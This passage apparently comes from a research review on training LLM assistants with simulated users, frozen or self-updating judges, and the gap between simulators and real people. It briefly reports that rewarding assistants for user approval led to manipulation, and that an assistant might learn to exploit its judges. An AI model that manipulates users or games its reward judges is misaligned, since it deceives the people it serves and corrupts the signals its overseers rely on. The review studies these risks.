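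Retraining didn't work with every verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because the prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues note that they may not have found the best settings for these cases.

Updating a judge without any outside standard can make its errors worse. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that judged its own answers and trained on those judgments. They corrupted some of its initial judgments, leaving 72.1% in agreement with GPT-5. After the same first update, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself, but by only 0.1 with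 a frozen judge. When 17.0% of the initial judgments agreed with GPT-5, the further drops were 48.8 points with self-judging and 6.0 with a frozen judge.

Self-judging can work, and without the added errors it raised quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. But the policy and the judge shared weights, so training on bad verdicts also damaged the judge. A frozen judge repeats its errors, but training the policy on them doesn't make the judge worse.

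Updating also makes the reward harder to interpret. In *Cooper*, the reward stayed around 0.5 while the policy became more accurate, because the reward model was changing too. The reward curve therefore couldn't show progress, and the researchers had to test both models separately. The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions stayed within half a point of 89.7%, so updating didn't make it less reliable in this case. The 2025 study *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* gives a reason to include new questions in such tests. It found that continued training helped judges adapt more evenly to answers from older and newer models, but all the judges did somewhat worse on questions that weren't in their training data.

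## Whether skills learned with a fixed partner carry over to other partners and to people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant with four different simulated users and had people compare some of the results. Every simulator stayed fixed during training, so the experiment shows how much the choice of fixed partner matters.

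### One assistant, four simulated users

All four simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Three role-play a user from a prompt. The simplest gets a goal and some general instructions, such as to avoid too much detail. Another opens with a real user's first message, and a third has a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between people and OpenAI models.

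The assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, talked with one of these users for up to five turns without seeing the user's goal. Two open models, which could see the goal, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and GRPO used the average of their scores as the reward. Only the simulator differed between the training runs.

For the human test, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn they chose between replies from two anonymous assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply, for at least five turns.

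| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the simplest role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. Each assistant came from a single training run, so the intervals don't cover the variation between runs.

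Of the assistants trained with role-players, people tested only the one trained with the simplest. The others did better than it on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, where different judges checked each reply against a list of requirements. The original assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6% with the simplest role-player, 56.6% with real opening messages, 57.7% with personas and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench draws on held-out WildChat conversations, so it may favour a simulator that learned from WildChat, but the human test doesn't have this problem.

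Using a newer 32-billion-parameter model as the persona role-player brought no significant improvement, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better training partner. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters did raise the assistant's score, to 64.8%.

### Held-out simulators catch only part of the problem

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with simulators they hadn't trained with, including one fine-tuned on WildChat conversations from a different period. The table shows how many points each assistant gained over the original, on a scale of 0 to 100.

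| Simulated user in the test | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 20.0 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Persona role-player | 16.7 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12.0 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 11.9 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 points with every user. It gained about as much with a second fine-tuned simulator, which none of the assistants had trained with, as with its own. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player lost about 40% of its gain with that second simulator.

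Even so, an improvement of 11.9 points remained, although people showed no preference for this assistant. Scores and preferences aren't directly comparable, and people tested the assistant only on writing tasks. But the simulator tests used the same judges as training, so an assistant that had learned to exploit those judges would still have scored well, even with a held-out partner.

None of these experiments trains the partner, so they can't show whether the choice of partner matters more than whether it is frozen. IB-RL's telesales results with a held-out customer allow a rough comparison for the larger seller. Choosing a better frozen customer raised success per call by 10 points, and training the customer added another 6.

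### When a prompted user is good enough

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) found that people did benefit from an assistant trained with a prompted simulator. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant to ask questions before writing a prompt for an image generator. For each training task, they took a detailed description of a photograph, removed 1 to 15 details, and turned the rest into a short request.

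Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played a user who knew the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. A judge checked the assistant's final prompt for each missing detail with a yes-or-no question, and the reward was the share of those details that were present.

When it could ask one question for each missing detail in new photographs, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterward. Without questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guessing.

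In a preregistered test, 76 people tried to recreate photographs with the original and trained assistants in a total of 456 sessions. They wrote their own requests and stopped answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, their images matched the photographs significantly better, and they answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time.

A prompted user may have been enough here because it only had to state a fact when asked, which a prompted model can do well. In open-ended writing, the assistant also has to cope with vague reactions and changes of mind. The WildBench results fit this explanation, since the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was 12.9 points in creative writing but not statistically significant in math or coding.

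More realism didn't always help, either. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with a simulated user who could stop answering at any point. When they tested both assistants with such impatient users, the one trained with an impatient user recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with a patient user. They didn't try a simulator fine-tuned on human messages, which might have improved the results.

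### An earlier test in a cooking game

Researchers studied this question before language models became common training partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) compared agents trained by self-play, or within a population of other learning agents, with agents trained with a model of human play as their partner. The agents played a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together.

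The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than the agents trained with it. Tests with real people showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The agents trained with the human model did better because they adapted to what the other player was doing. Self-play agents tended to play as if their partner would play optimally or the way they did.

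The partners in this comparison differed in two ways. The human model was fixed and imitated people, while the self-play partner kept learning and did not imitate people. The result supports practising with a partner that resembles people, but it doesn't show that freezing the partner helped.

Later work with the game suggests that a large pool of partners can still lack any that behave like the people an agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner trained by self-play learns to make onion soup. An agent that practises with these partners spoils the plans of a person who prefers tomatoes.

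Besides using human data, another possible remedy is to train an agent on deliberately different ways of playing together. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did this and tested the agent with 25 people. In one kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score significantly above 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.045).

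### Fit the user, freeze it, then train the policy

Wang, Yuan and colleagues use a similar order of work for dialogue and call it calibrated interactive RL:

1. Fine-tune a simulator on recorded dialogues, with only the user's turns counting toward the loss.
2. Freeze the simulator.
3. Train the policy with GRPO in complete conversations with the simulator.

The method addresses two sources of context shift, the difference between the conversation histories a policy is trained on and those it encounters in use. A policy that learns only from recorded conversations isn't trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. A math tutor trained this way might confuse a student with an error and have no practice at responding. Training in live conversations with a simulated student removes this problem, but the simulated student may not react as a real one would. The method's first step is meant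 to reduce the difference between simulated and real students.

Errors can accumulate because each turn becomes part of the history for the next. Let $\Delta_t$ measure how far the histories at turn $t$ differ in probability between training and use, and suppose that every turn adds at most $\epsilon$:

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\epsilon$$

If the conversations start out the same, the difference is at most $\epsilon$ after one turn, $2\epsilon$ after two, and so on. When the policy can earn up to $R_{\max}$ at every turn, adding up the possible errors over $H$ turns gives the researchers' limit on the gap between simulated and real rewards, here with the same error at every turn:

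$$R_{\max}\,\epsilon\,(1+2+\dots+H)=R_{\max}\,\epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon=0.02$, the limit is $0.56R_{\max}$ for seven turns and $2.1R_{\max}$ for fourteen. Doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the limit, so the researchers describe the growth as quadratic.

This is a worst case, and differences may shrink if a user or policy brings the conversation back on course. The quadratic growth also depends on a reward at every turn. The experiments gave a reward only at the end, and in that case the same argument gives a limit of $R_{\max}\,\epsilon H$, which grows linearly with the conversation's length.

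On the math tutoring task, training on recorded conversations raised accuracy to 85.0%, a smaller gain than live training produced with either simulator. On the editing task, however, training on recorded conversations gave a similarity score of 33.8, close to the result of live training with the fine-tuned simulator, while live training with the prompted simulator left the score lower than before training.

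The experiments don't show how well the method prepares a policy for talking with people. The paper says the simulator was fitted to human dialogues, but a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in them. The same model played the user in the tests, so the fine-tuned simulator had learned to imitate the test user. Its advantage shows that it helps to train a policy with a partner like the one it will meet.

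### How MIMESIS builds its simulated user

*MIMESIS*, from Meta, follows the same order but starts from human conversations. In the first of three training stages, the 9-billion-parameter simulator, a Qwen3.5 model, learned to predict the next human message, using 21.2 million examples. In the second, it learned to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies.

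The last stage was reinforcement learning on 24 simulation tasks, one of which teaches difficult behaviour directly. The researchers had used GPT-5.6 to search the 2,155 conversations for ways users made the assistant's work harder and to combine the results into 13 patterns.

| What the pattern concerns | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Judges answers by an unstated standard; adds requirements after progress; adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution; packs many demands into one request |
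| Information | Doesn't fully answer clarifying questions; leaves something out and then blames the assistant; presents a false claim as fact; contradicts an earlier statement |
| Course of the conversation | Switches to another goal too early; drops a request unfinished; keeps asking for something impossible |
| Tone | Shows impatience without explaining what is wrong; belittles the assistant or acts entitled |

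Unstated standards were by far the most common pattern, at 40.7% of the cases found. In training, the simulator plays a customer talking to a frozen support agent and either acts out one of the patterns or behaves normally. GPT-5.5 grades whether the pattern appears, whether it comes at a sensible point, and whether the customer sounds natural and sticks to the facts of the case. The reward is halved if the simulator describes the pattern instead of acting it out.

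The researchers then froze the simulator and trained agents with it. They trained a comparison group with GPT-5.5 as the user, also using GRPO. The tests covered eight environments, three of them new to the agents, and nine simulated users that neither group had encountered in training.

The agents trained with the 9-billion-parameter simulator scored higher with all nine users, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. The gains ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 as the user to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A much smaller model was therefore the better fixed partner, which agrees with Suh and colleagues' finding that a more capable role-player doesn't necessarily train a better assistant.

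Another method also uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the user's thought and next message and writes a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. The training update then gives more weight to words that the agent would have been more likely to choose if it had seen the note. This raised the average to 31.09 and again improved results with all nine users, though the agent doesn't see the notes or thoughts when it is used after training.

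### What a test with people would add

The results with the nine users make it unlikely that the agents had only learned habits specific to the MIMESIS simulator. They are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments, because every test compared the same trained agents on the same tasks. The users also have a lot in common. Five are general-purpose models playing a user, and one of the others, Osim-8B, comes from a project whose data and training tasks MIMESIS also used. If the agents rely on something all these models do, such as answering questions patiently, these tests can't detect it.

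A test with people would show whether the agents cope with users outside this range. It could also measure things the environments don't score, such as whether people would want to use the agent again. The human test by Suh and colleagues supports the general approach of fitting a simulator to real conversations, but it used a different simulator and only writing tasks. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much people would benefit from agents trained with MIMESIS.

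### A simulated user that also keeps score

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also use a simulator's private reactions to guide training, but they use them as the reward. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a thought and a rating from 1 to 5. The average rating over the conversation can then serve as the assistant's reward, with no separate judge.

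The researchers fine-tuned the simulators on WildChat conversations. WildChat's users didn't rate the replies, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred their assessments from the conversations. To check the simulators' ratings, the researchers used 909 other conversations that people had rated. The 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size.

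They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant in five ways and measured the share of WildBench requirements it met.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned without assessments | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
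| Fine-tuned with assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned with assessments | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Dropping the judge cut computation by more than half without hurting the results. The choice of simulator made little difference, and the order of the methods is uncertain because standard deviations reached about one point. Suh and colleagues found a much larger gap between prompted and fine-tuned simulators on the same benchmark. The gap may be smaller in this study because even the prompted simulator's conversations began with a real person's message, but the two studies also used different assistants and judges.

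In experiments by Williams and colleagues, rewarding assistants for a user's approval led to manipulation. The assistants trained by Naous and colleagues hadn't only learned to please the simulator, because they also improved on WildBench, where an outside judge scores replies using detailed checklists. But WildBench scores only a single reply to each request, and Naous and colleagues did not test the trained assistants with people.

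### How far simulated users are from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of simulators with people. In it, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, always with the same GPT-5.2 agent. The researchers trained no agents, but their results show what a policy might fail to learn from simulated customers.

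The simulators that played customers were wordier and more polite than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators.

*MIMESIS* reports the same 63.6% success rate with real users and closely matching values for other human measures, so it probably uses these human data. But its simulated customers talked to a GPT-5.5 agent, so a stronger agent may explain part of the even larger gap it reports with leading models.

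Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index of how closely simulators resemble people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. All four simulators trained to act like users or people scored below 68. One of them, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o, even though it was trained on data from WildChat users, much like the simulator that worked well for Suh and colleagues.

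The researchers think these specialised models struggled to follow the detailed role instructions. A simulator playing a customer in these tasks has to remember order details and stick to conditions, while one playing a WildChat user mostly has to react like a person. Learning from human messages can therefore make a simulator better for one kind of training and worse for another. Improving the prompt isn't a simple fix either. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

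A program's measure of success also differed from people's. Human customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. A policy could therefore keep its measured success rate when it moves from simulators to people and still leave many people dissatisfied.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulator results aren't a safe basis for choosing between them.
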